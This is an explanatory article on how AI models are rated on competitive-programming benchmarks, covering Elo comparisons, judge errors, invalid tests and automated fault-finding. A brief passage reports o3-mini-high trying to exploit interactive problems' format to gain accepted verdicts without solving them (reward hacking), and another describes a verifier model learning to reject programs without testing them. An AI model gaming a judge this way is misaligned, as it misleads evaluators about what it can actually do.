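Of the remaining 40 rounds, 29 are Division 2 or educational rounds. Nemotron-Cascade 2 averaged 2152 in these, often placing first or second, and 2761 in the 11 harder rounds. The highest rating a model can get in the 29 easier rounds averages roughly 2170, so a model that won all of them and averaged 3800 in the rest would get only about 2620 overall. GPT-5.2 was already close to that at 2590, so this set of contests can show little further improvement in the strongest models.

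Quan and colleagues had noticed a milder form of the effect. Most of their models got their best ratings in Division 4, but o1-mini, the strongest, got 1906 in Division 3 and 1792 in Division 4. They attribute this to models doing best in contests that match their skill, but a ceiling on Division 4 ratings could also produce this pattern.

### Which published ratings can be compared

The ratings for o4-mini show how much the conditions matter for a single model.

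| Source | Method | Attempts and tools | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, June 2025 | Problem method | One attempt, no tools, high reasoning setting | 2116 |
| *Nemotron-Cascade*, 2025 | Rank method, 51 rounds | Eight attempts, high reasoning setting | 2169 |
| Yang, Liu and colleagues, March 2026 | Rank method, 40 rounds | Eight attempts, high reasoning setting | 2266 |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Codeforces rating | Several attempts, with a terminal | 2719 |

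The spread is 603 points. Extra attempts and tools probably explain much of OpenAI's lead, as the previous section described. The first two figures are close, but that doesn't mean the methods agree, because eight attempts and the time bonus raise the second figure while the low ceilings in easy rounds lower it.

The safest comparisons are between models in the same test. Yang, Liu and colleagues rated many models on 40 rounds held between January and July 2025.

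| Model | Rating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (high) | 2590 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2440 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 2353 |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2, with Python | 2345 |
| Kimi-K2.5-1T-thinking | 2333 |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | 2320 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (high) | 2320 |

GPT-5.2's 150-point lead over Gemini 3 Pro is probably real, given that it also solved more medium problems on LiveCodeBench Pro. The next five models are within 33 points of one another, and their order is close to arbitrary, because one unlucky problem can lower a model's rating for a round by several hundred points and its average over 40 rounds by ten or twenty.

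In early 2026, Google gave its models much higher ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 2887 on LiveCodeBench Pro, and Gemini 3 Deep Think, which spends more computation on each answer, got 3455 on Codeforces. Both ratings would be remarkable for a person, since only about 0.02% of Codeforces users are rated above 3000. The 568-point gap between the models reflects differences between the tests as well as the systems, because a LiveCodeBench Pro rating comes from the problem method and a Codeforces rating usually comes from places in contests. If both were ordinary Elo ratings on the same scale, Deep Think would have a 96% chance of beating Gemini 3.1 Pro in a contest.

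Deep Think's 3455 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 2887 should not be added to Nvidia's table. Nvidia's procedure could not produce a rating of 3455, because the ceilings in the easier rounds keep every average below about 2700. The 447-point difference between Gemini 3 Pro's 2440 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 2887 should not be read as progress either. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rating is best compared with those of other models given the same LiveCodeBench Pro problems and the same number of attempts. Deep Think's is best compared with that of a model tested on the same contests, under similar rules for attempts, tools and penalties. OpenAI and Google have both released stronger models since, so none of these ratings shows the best that current models can do.

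In *Assessing the Impact of Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Algorithmic Problem-Solving*, Baggio, Lunardi and colleagues (2026) gave models solved examples similar to each test problem and measured the benefit partly with the problem method. They argue that Elo ratings allow comparison with other benchmarks even when the problems differ. The formula corrects for the problems' average difficulty, but can't correct for their type or for whether a model has seen them before. In Zheng and colleagues' results by division, the same formula gave o4-mini-high ratings up to 395 points apart.

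Baggio and colleagues' test set differs from LiveCodeBench Pro in both respects. Its problems come from CodeContests, a collection older than most of the models they tested. Of the 165 test problems, they kept only the 81 for which their system could find a similar solved problem, and this selection may favour standard techniques over original ideas. With 81 problems, chance gives each rating a standard error of at least 39 points, and the actual error is higher because many of the problems are very easy or very hard for the models.

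## How far an accepted verdict can be trusted

Pass rates and Elo ratings are only as reliable as the judge's verdicts. *AutoCode* (2025) defines Accepted as passing every test within the time and memory limits. An accepted program may therefore still fail on an input that the problem allows but the tests don't include.

No judge could check every input for Best Run, the example problem about a shop's profits. A single day allows about two billion possible inputs, and two days allow about four billion billion. A few dozen tests cover almost none of them, so the setters have to guess which mistakes contestants will make.

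*Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) gives an example of an incorrect program that passed all of a benchmark's tests for a problem. Another program also passed them all, but on a new valid input of seven numbers, it printed 159 while the incorrect program printed 167.

### False positives and false negatives

A false positive is a wrong program that the judge accepts, and a false negative is a correct program that it rejects. Some papers swap the names. *Codehacks* (Hort and Moonen, 2025) uses "false negative" for a faulty program that passes all the tests, probably because software testers count finding a bug as a positive result.

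The rates are even easier to confuse than the names. Suppose a judge receives 100 correct and 100 wrong programs for Best Run, and accepts 98 of the correct ones and 5 of the wrong ones.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of correct programs (true positive rate, or recall) | 98 of 100 | 98% |
| Acceptance of wrong programs (false positive rate) | 5 of 100 | 5% |
| Share of accepted programs that are wrong (100% minus precision) | 5 of 103 | 4.9% |

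The last two figures in the table are close only because half of the programs were correct. If the same judge received 10 correct programs and 1,000 wrong ones, it would still accept about 5% of the wrong ones, but about 84% of the accepted programs would be wrong. In the AlphaCode paper, Li, Choi and colleagues use "false positive rate" for the last figure, the share of accepted programs that are wrong, although statisticians normally use it for the share of wrong programs that are accepted.

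### Why judges accept wrong programs

The simplest reason a judge accepts a wrong program is that its tests miss an edge case. For Best Run, an input containing only losses catches the program that starts at zero, but a program with a slightly different mistake can pass even that test.

*Beyond the Verdict* (2026) describes such a mistake in a submission that passed all the official tests of the USA Computing Olympiad. The program used a sentinel, a number that stands for "no value yet", but that number could also occur as a real value. Suppose a program for Best Run stores −1 to mean that it has no best total yet. On the input −1, −5, it correctly finds a best total of −1 on the first day. On the second day, it interprets that −1 as "no value yet" and replaces it with −5. The same program gives the right answer for −4, −2, −7, the input that exposes the zero-start program, and for nearly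 every random input.

Standard measures of test quality do not reveal these gaps. Liu, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Who Judges the Judge*, examined faulty programs that an online judge had accepted. The judge's tests had run every line in 88.2% of these programs and taken every branch in 78.9%. For 32.5%, the tests had a perfect mutation score, which means they could detect every small change the researchers' software made to the program. The zero-start program shows how tests can cover all the code and still miss a fault. Its fault lies in a starting value, so the example test alone runs every line and takes both sides of every comparison.

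Slow programs pass when the tests are too small or have the wrong shape. He, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *HARDTESTGEN*, give the example of a problem that asks for the sum of the distances from all the nodes of a tree to its root. Every node in a tree except the root hangs from another node. A naive program walks each path separately, so its running time depends on the tree's depth. If a tree has 200,000 nodes and each hangs from a random earlier one, the average depth is about 12 and the program takes about 2.4 million steps. If the nodes form a single chain, it takes about 20 billion. Both trees are the maximum size, but only the chain makes the program run too slowly to pass.

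*Beyond the Verdict* found a similar gap in another official set of tests. One submission sorted items into groups and then ran a loop whose number of iterations was the square of the largest group's size. It received full marks because no official test contained a group large enough to make it exceed the time limit.

More tests usually make an accepted verdict more reliable. In *OJBench* (2025), every model's score fell as the number of tests per problem rose, even for strong models such as o4-mini. But a program must pass every test to be accepted, so adding tests can never raise a score. A falling score may mean that the new tests catch wrong programs, or that some of the tests are wrong.

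### Why judges reject correct programs

Problem statements specify constraints on the input, and a correct program may rely on them. A test that violates these constraints is invalid, and a program that fails it may still be correct.

Li, Choi and colleagues made most of the tests in CodeContests, the collection released with AlphaCode, by randomly changing existing inputs, for example by raising a number by one or swapping two characters. They kept a changed input if 30 correct programs gave the same output for it, but such agreement does not make the input valid. Suppose a change raised the number of days in Best Run from 6 to 7 without adding a seventh figure. Some correct programs would crash, while others would ignore the stated number and print 5. If all 30 programs ignored the number, the test would stay in the collection and reject every correct program that crashed.

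Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeContests+*, wrote programs to check whether each test input followed the rules in its problem statement. Only 67.1% of the 1.18 million generated tests in CodeContests did. Some invalid tests are harmless. For example, a daily profit of 1,000,000,001 breaks the rules of Best Run, but most correct programs would still handle it.

Wang, Liu and colleagues ran 1.72 million contest submissions, some correct and some wrong, on the CodeContests tests for 10,166 problems. For more than 4,000 of these problems, the tests accepted at most 10% of the correct programs. They also rejected at least 90% of the wrong ones, but only because they rejected nearly every program. The researchers blame invalid tests and missing checkers. Human problem setters make mistakes too, and one problem at the 2007 ICPC World Finals had an incorrect test.

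Invalid tests can also make a reliable judge appear to have accepted faulty programs. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) had five AI agents write new tests for 106 AtCoder problems, then ran the tests on programs that AtCoder had accepted. They dismissed 1,094 apparent failures because only invalid inputs broke the program, and 906 faulty programs remained after all their checks. Without the validity check, they would have reported more than twice as many.

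A test can have a valid input but a wrong reference output. Evaluators who lack the official outputs usually take them from programs they believe to be correct. Xie and colleagues first used the output on which eight accepted programs agreed. They then compared one agent's 729 apparent failures with the outputs of a larger sample of 80 accepted programs. In 125 cases, the majority agreed with the supposedly faulty program, and 123 of these cases came from a single problem. A benchmark with that problem's reference outputs would have rejected many correct programs.

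Majority votes among AI-written programs carry a similar risk, because models tend to make the same mistakes. On a set of newer Codeforces problems, Xie and colleagues found 15 inputs for which more AI-written programs gave the same wrong answer than gave the right one.

Correct programs also fail when a problem has several valid outputs and the judge has no checker. If Best Run asked for the first and last day, profits of 5, −5 and 5 would have three correct answers: days 1 to 1, days 1 to 3 and days 3 to 3. A judge that stored only one of these answers would reject a program that printed either of the others. He, Choi and colleagues found that 25.4% of the problems in their collection needed a checker.

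*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) measured the combined effect of missing checkers and malformed tests on 122 CodeContests problems. For 35 of them, the tests rejected at least one program that the collection listed as correct. If a model makes many attempts at such a problem, one of its correct programs may happen to print the stored answer, so some of its gain from extra attempts is luck.

Checkers can have bugs too, so adding one doesn't guarantee a correct verdict. *CodeHacker* (2026) looks for checkers that accept invalid outputs or reject valid alternatives. For example, in the version of Best Run that asks for two days, a checker that only confirmed that both days exist would accept almost any answer.

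### Time limits and programming languages

Python runs more slowly than C++, and a longer time limit doesn't always make up for the difference. Suppose a correct solution takes 50 million simple steps. C++ might need 0.05 seconds, while standard Python, at perhaps 20 million steps per second, would need 2.5 seconds. The Python program would fail a one-second limit even if the evaluators doubled it.

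*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese AI company StepFun, tested eight models in C++, Python and Java. The 53 problems came from Codeforces Division 2 rounds between September 2024 and February 2025, and each model wrote eight programs per problem in each language. StepFun doubled the time limits for Python and Java. It ran the Python programs with the standard interpreter instead of PyPy, which is often much faster.

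| Model | C++ | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 3.5 Flash | 86.1% | 81.5% | 77.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.5% | 74.1% | 81.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 81.6% | 66.5% | 80.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72.2% | 68.4% | 68.9% |

All eight models did best in C++, and their Python scores were between 3 and 15 points lower. The language can also change the ranking. DeepSeek V3.2 beat Claude Opus 4.5 by more than 9 points in C++ but was about 2 points behind in Python, or one problem out of 53.

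Time limits can't explain all of these differences. Step 3.5 Flash did worst in Java, which normally runs much faster than Python and had the same doubled limit, so the model is probably less skilled at writing Java. Slow execution is a better explanation for DeepSeek's results, since it scored almost as well in Java as in C++ and much worse in Python. Counting the Time Limit Exceeded rejections would help separate the two causes.

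Whether rejecting a slow Python program is a false negative depends on what the evaluators want to measure. The verdict is right under contest rules, because contestants choose their language and accept the risk. But evaluators who require Python and treat the score as a measure of reasoning will underrate a model that found the right method.

### Programs that exploit the judge

A model can also try to get an accepted verdict without solving the problem. Zheng and colleagues found that o3-mini-high sometimes tried to exploit the format of interactive problems, in which a program exchanges messages with the judge. They call this reward hacking, a general term for scoring well on a measure without doing the intended task. They describe individual cases, which don't show how often it happened or how much it affected scores.

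More tests of the usual kind may not stop this, because the weakness is in how the judge and the program communicate. Other shortcuts are easier to block. If every test for a yes-or-no problem has the answer YES, a program that always prints YES will pass. Li, Choi and colleagues therefore removed problems from their evaluation sets if all the tests had the same correct output.

### How often faulty programs get through

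*Who Judges the Judge* is the best-known study of errors by an official judge. Liu, Han and colleagues ran new tests on 541,552 solutions that the AtCoder judge had accepted, covering 939 problems. They found faulty solutions to 43.4% of the problems and 3,440 bugs in total.

The 43.4% is the share of problems with at least one faulty accepted solution, not the share of accepted solutions that were faulty. The average problem had 577 accepted solutions. If one accepted solution in a thousand were faulty, and faults were randomly distributed, a problem with 577 accepted solutions would have a 44% chance of having at least one faulty one.

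The number of bugs is a better guide. If each bug belongs to a different solution, about 0.6% of the accepted solutions were faulty. The bugs must also have been concentrated in certain problems, because 3,440 bugs scattered at random would have affected about 97% of the problems.

The more recent audit by Xie and colleagues found a higher share of faulty programs. Of 20,375 accepted C++ programs, tests from one agent exposed 589 as faulty (2.9%), and tests from all five agents together exposed 906 (4.4%). These are minimums for that sample, since the agents' tests also miss bugs. The audit excluded programs whose only fault was slowness, because the researchers couldn't tell whether the problem setters had meant to reject them. It covered only the first 200 or so accepted programs for each of 106 problems, so neither percentage applies to AtCoder as a whole.

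Hort and Moonen report that Codeforces users had made 393,382 successful hacks by November 2024, each of which broke a program that had passed the tests so far. About three quarters of the hacks caused a wrong answer, and about a fifth made the program too slow. Codeforces adds the input from every successful hack to the final tests, so these numbers are better evidence about the early tests than about the final verdicts.

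The tests that came with early AI datasets were much weaker. In 2022, Li, Choi and colleagues took 50 problems from each of several collections and manually checked one accepted program per problem.

| Collection | Average tests per problem | Accepted programs that were wrong | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 8 | 30% | not measured |
| APPS | 21 | 60% | 70% |
| CodeContests, before extra tests and filtering | 12 | 62% | 88% |
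| CodeContests, final version | 204 | 4% | 46% |

The 4% is two programs out of 50, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. The extra tests did little to catch slow programs, which made up most of the 46%. These tests also came from the mutation process that produced so many invalid inputs. CodeContests became much better at rejecting wrong programs, but for thousands of problems it also rejected most of the correct ones.

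The percentages depend on the model as well as the tests. The programs came from a small model, with 1 billion parameters, that was given up to a million attempts per problem, so even a rare kind of faulty program had many chances to pass the tests. Later, He, Choi and colleagues wrote that 60% of the programs that pass APPS's tests are wrong, but the share would be much lower for a model that usually solves the problems.

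### How judge errors change a score

A simple formula shows why. Let *p* be the share of a model's programs that are correct, *a* the share of correct programs that the judge accepts, and *b* the share of wrong programs that it accepts. The observed pass rate is

$$S = p\,a + (1-p)\,b.$$

If only 2% of a model's programs on a hard tier are correct, and the judge accepts 98% of correct programs and 5% of wrong ones, the model scores about 6.9%, more than three times its true rate. Correct programs contribute 0.02 × 0.98, or 1.96%, to that score, and wrong ones contribute 0.98 × 0.05, or 4.9%, so about 71% of the accepted programs are wrong.

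The same judge has a very different effect on stronger models.

| True rate | Observed score | Share of accepted programs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 100% |
| 2% | 6.9% | 71% |
| 20% | 23.6% | 17% |
| 50% | 51.5% | 5% |
| 90% | 88.7% | 0.6% |
| 100% | 98.0% | 0% |

If a judge rejects 2% of correct programs, a perfect model scores 98%. When the best models approach that ceiling, the judge's errors may account for their entire remaining gap to 100%. These false negatives matter most near the top of the scale. False positives, where the judge accepts an incorrect program, matter most on hard problems and for weak models.

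If evaluators know both error rates, they can reverse the formula to estimate the true rate:

$$p=\frac{S-b}{a-b}.$$

StepFun published enough information to try this. It ran correct and failed submissions from the original contests through its own tests, which accepted all the correct ones and rejected 92.45% of the failed ones, so *a* is about 100% and *b* about 7.5%. The 92.45% matches 49 out of 53, which would be one failed program per problem. With these values, Step 3.5 Flash's C++ score of 86.1% implies a true rate of about 85%. The score of MiMo-V2 Flash, the weakest of the eight models, drops further, from 46.9% to about 43%.

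These corrections are rough. With four accepted programs out of 53, *b* could plausibly be from 2% to 18%, which would put MiMo-V2 Flash's true rate between 35% and 46%. The failed submissions StepFun chose also came from human contestants, and a judge might accept a model's wrong programs more or less often.

False positives can inflate a model's pass rate much more when it gets extra attempts. Suppose a model can't solve any of the problems, but each of its wrong programs has an independent 5% chance of being accepted. Its pass@1 is 5%, and its pass@10 is 40%. If the judge instead accepts every wrong program on 5% of the problems and none on the others, pass@10 stays at 5%. Real judges probably fall between these extremes, since their faults cluster in certain problems but don't make them accept every wrong program.

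This inflation does not affect every hard tier. In Zheng and colleagues' tests of June 2025, all 20 models scored zero on the hard problems. Even if there were only 13 of these problems, the models would have produced 260 wrong programs, and a judge that accepted 5% of them would have passed about 13. The actual judge passed none, so its acceptance rate for those programs was probably below about 1.2%. However, many of them may have been so poor that almost any test would have caught them. Stronger models make subtler mistakes, and the same tests might miss more of those.

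## Ways to make the verdict more reliable

Evaluators can avoid many of the errors of a home-made judge by using the contest site's judge instead. They can also generate better tests, ask experts to review them, or search for an input that makes a program fail, repeating the search for each accepted program.

### The contest site's own judge

CodeElo and ProBench both submit models' programs to the sites the problems came from, where the official checkers can handle problems with several correct answers. Quan and colleagues compared CodeElo with six earlier benchmarks partly on whether each could judge such problems.

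In *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took model-written programs that had passed LiveCodeBench's tests and submitted them to LeetCode. LeetCode's judge found errors in 20% of the programs for medium problems and 40% of those for hard ones. A model that scored 50% on hard problems under LiveCodeBench's tests would score 30% if LeetCode rejected 40% of its passing programs.

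Site rules and server load limit this approach. To find out which programs were correct, He and colleagues submitted about 18,000 of them, ten from each of three models for each of 600 Codeforces problems. They call the method far too slow for training, in which every attempt needs a verdict. Codeforces also prohibits automated submissions. *CodeHacker* calls it "fundamentally impermissible" to evaluate AI agents by sending generated test cases to public judges, because the traffic can slow the service for human contestants.

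With a site's permission, researchers can run programs through its own judge. In *Beyond Problem Solving*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called UOJ-Bench together with the Universal Online Judge (UOJ), a Chinese site, and submitted programs to it through an internal connection.

An official verdict can still be hard to reproduce, because sites change. UOJ has upgraded its hardware, and some programs that once exceeded the time limit now pass. The site also adds a test whenever a user finds an input that makes an accepted program fail, then rejudges every program with full marks on that problem. The added tests make the judge stricter, so a model's score could fall over time even if its programs stayed the same.

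*Beyond the Verdict* avoids this by running official tests on a private copy of the judge. Its researchers installed UOJ's open-source software on their own server and loaded the tests from the USA Computing Olympiad's 2026 contests. They kept a program only if it got the same score as before, and judged accepted programs several times in case small differences in running time changed the verdict. This works only if organisers publish their tests. AtCoder stopped publishing tests for new contests in December 2024, according to Ma and colleagues.

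### Generating tests

When the official tests are secret, evaluators have to make their own. For CodeContests+, Wang and colleagues replaced the faulty tests in CodeContests with tests produced by three kinds of program, all written by language models.

1. **Generator.** A model reads the problem, lists the rules for the input and thinks of mistakes that contestants might make. It then writes a program that produces inputs, along with about 20 commands for running it. For Best Run, the problem about a shop's profits, one command might produce 200,000 random figures and another 50 losses in a row.
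2. **Validator.** A second program checks whether each input obeys the rules. If one doesn't, the validator reports which rule it breaks, and the first model revises the generator.
3. **Checker.** For problems with several correct answers, a third program decides whether an output is valid.

A generator program can easily produce a test input of 200,000 numbers, which a language model would struggle to write out directly. A known correct solution then computes the expected outputs.

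The validator is the weak point. Wang and colleagues catch overly strict validators by running them on the example tests, but they have no automatic way to detect a missing rule. If the validator for Best Run omitted the limit of one billion on each day's figure, a test could include a profit of three billion, and a correct program that stores daily figures as 32-bit integers would fail.

To measure the improvement, Wang and colleagues counted the problems whose tests accepted at least 90% of correct programs and rejected at least 90% of wrong ones. CodeContests+ had almost twice as many such problems as CodeContests. Even a version with 25 tests per problem, a quarter as many as CodeContests, had over 80% more such problems, so the gain came from better tests and checkers rather than more tests.

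He and colleagues used a similar process for HardTests, a collection of 26,600 problems, but divided the inputs into four kinds:

- ten small inputs that a model writes directly, in the style of the example tests
- 20 random inputs from a program that follows the stated limits
- for problems with only a few possible answers, such as YES and NO, ten inputs for each answer in place of the random ones
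- inputs aimed at specific wrong solutions, which the model first describes and then tries to defeat

The expected outputs came from up to eight human solutions per problem, and two of the solutions had to agree on more than 90% of the inputs. With GPT-4o, the tests cost an average of 23 cents per problem.

*AutoCode* adds another kind of test by generating every possible small input. Best Run has 780 inputs of one to four days with every figure between −2 and 2. One of them, −1, −2, breaks the program from the previous section that uses −1 to mean "no value yet". Random figures between minus one billion and one billion would almost never break it. Small inputs can't expose slow programs, though, so *AutoCode* also generates large random inputs and inputs designed to take as long as possible.

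### Measuring a set of tests

To measure the quality of new tests, researchers run them on programs whose official verdicts they know. They report recall, the share of correct programs that the tests accept, and precision, the share of accepted programs that are correct. As the previous section showed, precision also depends on what share of the programs were correct, so precision figures are comparable only when they come from the same set of programs.

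He et al. compared three sets of tests using programs written by three models and by people. One set comes from TACO, a 2023 collection for which a model wrote the test inputs directly.

| Programs written by | Measure | CodeContests | TACO | HardTests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Precision | 51.6% | 61.0% | 79.2% |
| | Recall | 86.0% | 79.0% | 91.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Precision | 61.8% | 70.2% | 81.5% |
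| | Recall | 89.6% | 78.9% | 95.4% |
| GPT-4o | Precision | 84.7% | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| | Recall | 89.0% | 75.4% | 96.5% |
| People | Precision | 77.9% | 81.5% | 79.1% |
| | Recall | 86.3% | 80.8% | 93.0% |

HardTests has the best recall in all four cases, but its advantage in precision depends on who wrote the programs. The advantage is largest for programs by the smaller Qwen model and disappears for those written by people, where TACO is slightly more precise. The HardTests paper attributes this difference to slow programs. About 30% of the models' wrong programs exceeded the time limit, compared with 15% of the wrong human programs, and HardTests has more of the large inputs that expose slow programs.

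*CodeHacker* compared the same collections, along with CodeContests+, on programs written by humans. The results cover 1,000 problems with one correct output per input. The first column also includes 1,000 problems with several correct outputs per input.

| Tests | Valid inputs | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 71.4% | 99.0% | 76.3% |
| HardTests | 97.3% | 98.3% | 79.3% |
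| TACO | 81.8% | 96.5% | 83.7% |
| CodeContests+ | 99.7% | 96.0% | 85.7% |

HardTests again does worse than TACO at rejecting wrong human programs, so that result is probably not a fluke. *CodeHacker* removed invalid inputs before it ran the programs, which explains why the 99.0% for CodeContests seems to contradict the finding that its tests reject nearly all correct programs on thousands of problems. Without the invalid inputs, the CodeContests tests accepted nearly all correct programs, and their main fault was failing to catch wrong ones.

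### Why old programs are an imperfect guide

Tests that agree with past verdicts may be worse at catching a new model's mistakes. Ma and colleagues found that human errors vary much more than those of language models, which cluster tightly. They also found that tests built mainly from model-written data often miss bugs in human programs. In HardTests, the same tests performed differently on human and model programs. A test suite that rejects 95% of wrong programs from 2021 could therefore reject a higher or lower share of those that a model writes in 2026.

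A model may also overlook the same special case in the tests it writes as in its solutions. Ma and colleagues had models write complete tests, including the expected outputs. These tests caught fewer than 60% of wrong programs in many settings, and the models' own solutions passed the tests easily.

More tests of the same kind don't solve this. If one test exposes a faulty program with probability *p*, and the results of different tests have an average correlation *ρ*, Ma and colleagues estimate that *n* tests expose it with probability

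$$1-(1-p)^{m},\qquad m=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

Here *m* is the number of independent tests that would be as useful as the *n* correlated ones. As *n* grows, *m* approaches 1/*ρ* and can't exceed it. Suppose each test has a 10% chance of exposing the fault and the correlation is 0.05. Then 20 tests would expose it 66% of the time, 100 tests 83% and 1,000 tests 87%, with a limit of 88%. If the tests were independent, 100 would almost certainly expose the fault. The paper's experiments showed the same levelling off as the number of random inputs grew.

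Tests can also catch most wrong programs overall but still miss some on many problems. Ma and colleagues developed SAGA, a method in which a model studies correct and incorrect human programs before it writes tests. The tests caught 90.6% of the wrong programs in their collection, which has about 37 per problem, but they caught every wrong program for only 32.6% of the problems. If the misses had been scattered at random, that figure would have been about 3%, so the misses must be concentrated in certain problems. Evaluators could look for those problems and repair or remove them.

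### Expert review

Experienced contestants can write the parts that models get wrong. The USA Computing Olympiad publishes its tests but no validators, so *Beyond the Verdict* hired competitive programmers to write one for each of 39 problems. Six problems also needed a custom checker. One checker replays the swaps that a program prints, counts them and compares the resulting text with the target.

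*CodeHacker* uses experts only when its automatic process fails, which happened in fewer than 5% of cases, mostly on problems rated above 2000. In some of these problems, checking whether an input is valid is itself hard. For example, if the input must be a network with a route that visits every point exactly once, a validator would have to find such a route.

Experts can also inspect a sample of the results. *CodeHacker*'s reviewers looked at 600 generated inputs and found all of them valid. The true share of invalid inputs is probably below 0.5%, by the rule for zero results given in the section on first attempts.

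A stricter standard is to revise the tests until they make no errors on a large collection of known programs. This is useful because the experts have to explain every disagreement with the official verdicts. But even tests that correctly reject 100 wrong programs for a problem could still accept up to about 3% of similar ones. The actual rate could be higher, because experts who know which wrong programs still pass can add a test for each one. To estimate how well the tests work on unfamiliar programs, the experts would have to set some programs aside and not look at them until the tests were finished.

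### Attacking accepted programs

Most tests are written by people or models who have seen only the problem. Someone who can also read the program can write tests that target its particular weaknesses. For example, the Best Run program uses −1 to mean "no value yet", so someone reading the code could test it with an input whose best total is −1.

Codeforces contestants can hack each other's programs by finding inputs that make them fail. Hort and Moonen collected successful hacks in the Codehacks dataset so that researchers could use them to test model-written code. The inputs are useful because most of them cover special cases that the existing tests had missed. According to *CodeHacker*, researchers can't get the hacked programs through Codeforces' public interface, so hacks in Codehacks have to be matched to programs afterwards by checking which programs fail on them.

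*CodeHacker* automates the attack. It first attacks its own validator and checker to find and correct their mistakes. A model then reads a faulty program that has passed the existing tests, runs it on small inputs and calculates how slow it could become. Based on this analysis, the system tries three kinds of attack:

- large or unusually structured inputs that strain the program
- inputs that a model designs for a suspected flaw
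- collisions, for programs that compare long texts by converting them into short numbers

A collision occurs when two different texts produce the same number, so the program treats them as equal. Only about 0.4% of the programs compared texts using such numbers, but the system broke all of those.

The researchers added the successful inputs to CodeContests+. On the problems with a single correct output, the tests then rejected 96.3% of wrong programs, up from 85.7%, and accepted almost the same share of correct programs as before. The researchers also measured each step on the 1,000 problems with several correct outputs.

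| Tests and tools | Wrong programs rejected | Correct programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests+ | 82.2% | 95.3% |
| With the corrected validator | 82.1% | 95.5% |
| With the corrected checker as well | 84.0% | 96.6% |
| With the attack inputs as well | 96.1% | 96.4% |

The corrected validator slightly lowered the first figure because some invalid tests had been rejecting wrong programs by accident. Nearly all the improvement came from the attack inputs. Some of that gain may not carry over to new programs, because *CodeHacker* designs its inputs to break particular faulty programs in the collection.

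### How well models find faults

UOJ-Bench tests whether models can carry out such attacks. Its harder set contains 1,046 human-written programs that passed a problem's standard tests but failed on an input another user later found. A model is given the problem and one of these programs, and has to write code that generates a valid input on which the program fails. UOJ checks the input with a validator, computes the right answer with a reference solution and then runs the faulty program.

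In June 2026, Xu and colleagues reported that even the best model they tested missed more than half of these faults in a single attempt. *Beyond the Verdict* reported that, by October, newer models had done much better on the same set.

| Model | Reported | Programs broken in one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | June 2026 | 20.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | June 2026 | 44.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | October 2026 | 67.1% |
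| GPT-5.5 | October 2026 | 77.0% |

The two tests seem comparable, because *Beyond the Verdict* also ran GPT-OSS-120B and got 20.1%. More reasoning probably explains part of the progress. Claude Opus 4.5 broke only 9.0% in June, using about 1,600 tokens per program, while Opus 4.8 used about 54,000.

Repeated attempts help a great deal. On a random sample of 100 programs from the set, Gemini 3 Pro broke 93 when allowed up to 100 attempts at each. Lucky guesses do no harm, because UOJ checks whether the input breaks the program.

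Breaking a faulty program is still harder when the model can't solve the problem. Gemini 3 Pro broke 60% of the faulty programs on problems it had solved, but only 30% on the others. Attacks by models may therefore be least effective on the hardest problems, where accepting wrong programs distorts scores the most.

Xu and colleagues also looked for unknown faults. They chose 5,060 programs that still had full marks after UOJ had rejudged them on all its current tests. GPT-OSS-120B, with many attempts per program, found inputs that made more than 10% of them fail. The researchers deliberately took more programs from problems with many past hacks, so this figure is not an estimate of UOJ's overall error rate. It shows that on some problems many faults remained undiscovered after years of human attacks.

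### Cost and false alarms

Xu and colleagues estimate that thoroughly searching for faults in the roughly 100,000 programs that UOJ receives each year would cost about $100,000, compared with less than $500 for ordinary judging with tests.

The expense is easier to justify for a benchmark. *Beyond the Verdict* puts the average cost of one check by GPT-5.5 at about 29 cents in output tokens. Checking 400 accepted programs from each of 20 models, or 8,000 in total, would cost about $2,300. Evaluators could then keep every input that exposed a faulty program as an ordinary test and run it on later models' programs for almost nothing.

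A model's judgment alone is not enough to reject a program, because models wrongly reject many correct ones. UOJ-Bench contains only faulty programs, so it cannot measure how often this happens. *Beyond the Verdict* therefore tested models on 900 programs, a third of which had passed all the official tests. On the harder problems, GPT-5.5 classified about 20% of the accepted programs as faulty, and Claude Opus 4.8 about 32%.

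A valid input that breaks a program is strong evidence that the program is wrong, because anyone with a validator and a reference solution can confirm it. Failing to find such an input doesn't show that the program is right. *Beyond the Verdict* applied this idea when training its own small model, Arbiter. When the researchers rewarded Arbiter only for correct verdicts, it learned to reject most programs and almost stopped testing them, because 85% of the training programs were wrong. They then gave most of the reward for a rejection only if Arbiter also produced an input that broke the program. The share of faulty programs it could break rose from 41% to 63%, at a cost of less than half a cent per check.

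### Do stricter tests change the ranking?

*CodeHacker* rescored five models with its attack inputs. The last two columns are calculated from the scores, on the assumption that the stricter verdicts are right.

| Model | Original pass@1 | Stricter pass@1 | Accepted programs that now fail | Wrong programs that had passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 83.3% | 81.6% | 2.0% | 9.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.6% | 76.5% | 2.7% | 8.9% |
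| GPT-5 Mini | 78.4% | 76.7% | 2.2% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, without reasoning | 61.9% | 59.7% | 3.6% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 51.0% | 47.5% | 6.9% | 6.7% |

Every score fell, by 1.7 to 3.5 points, and the weakest model lost the most. Only Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini changed places. They were 0.2 points apart both before and after, which would be only four problems even on a benchmark of 2,000. The two are therefore best described as tied, although *CodeHacker* concludes that GPT-5 Mini is more robust.

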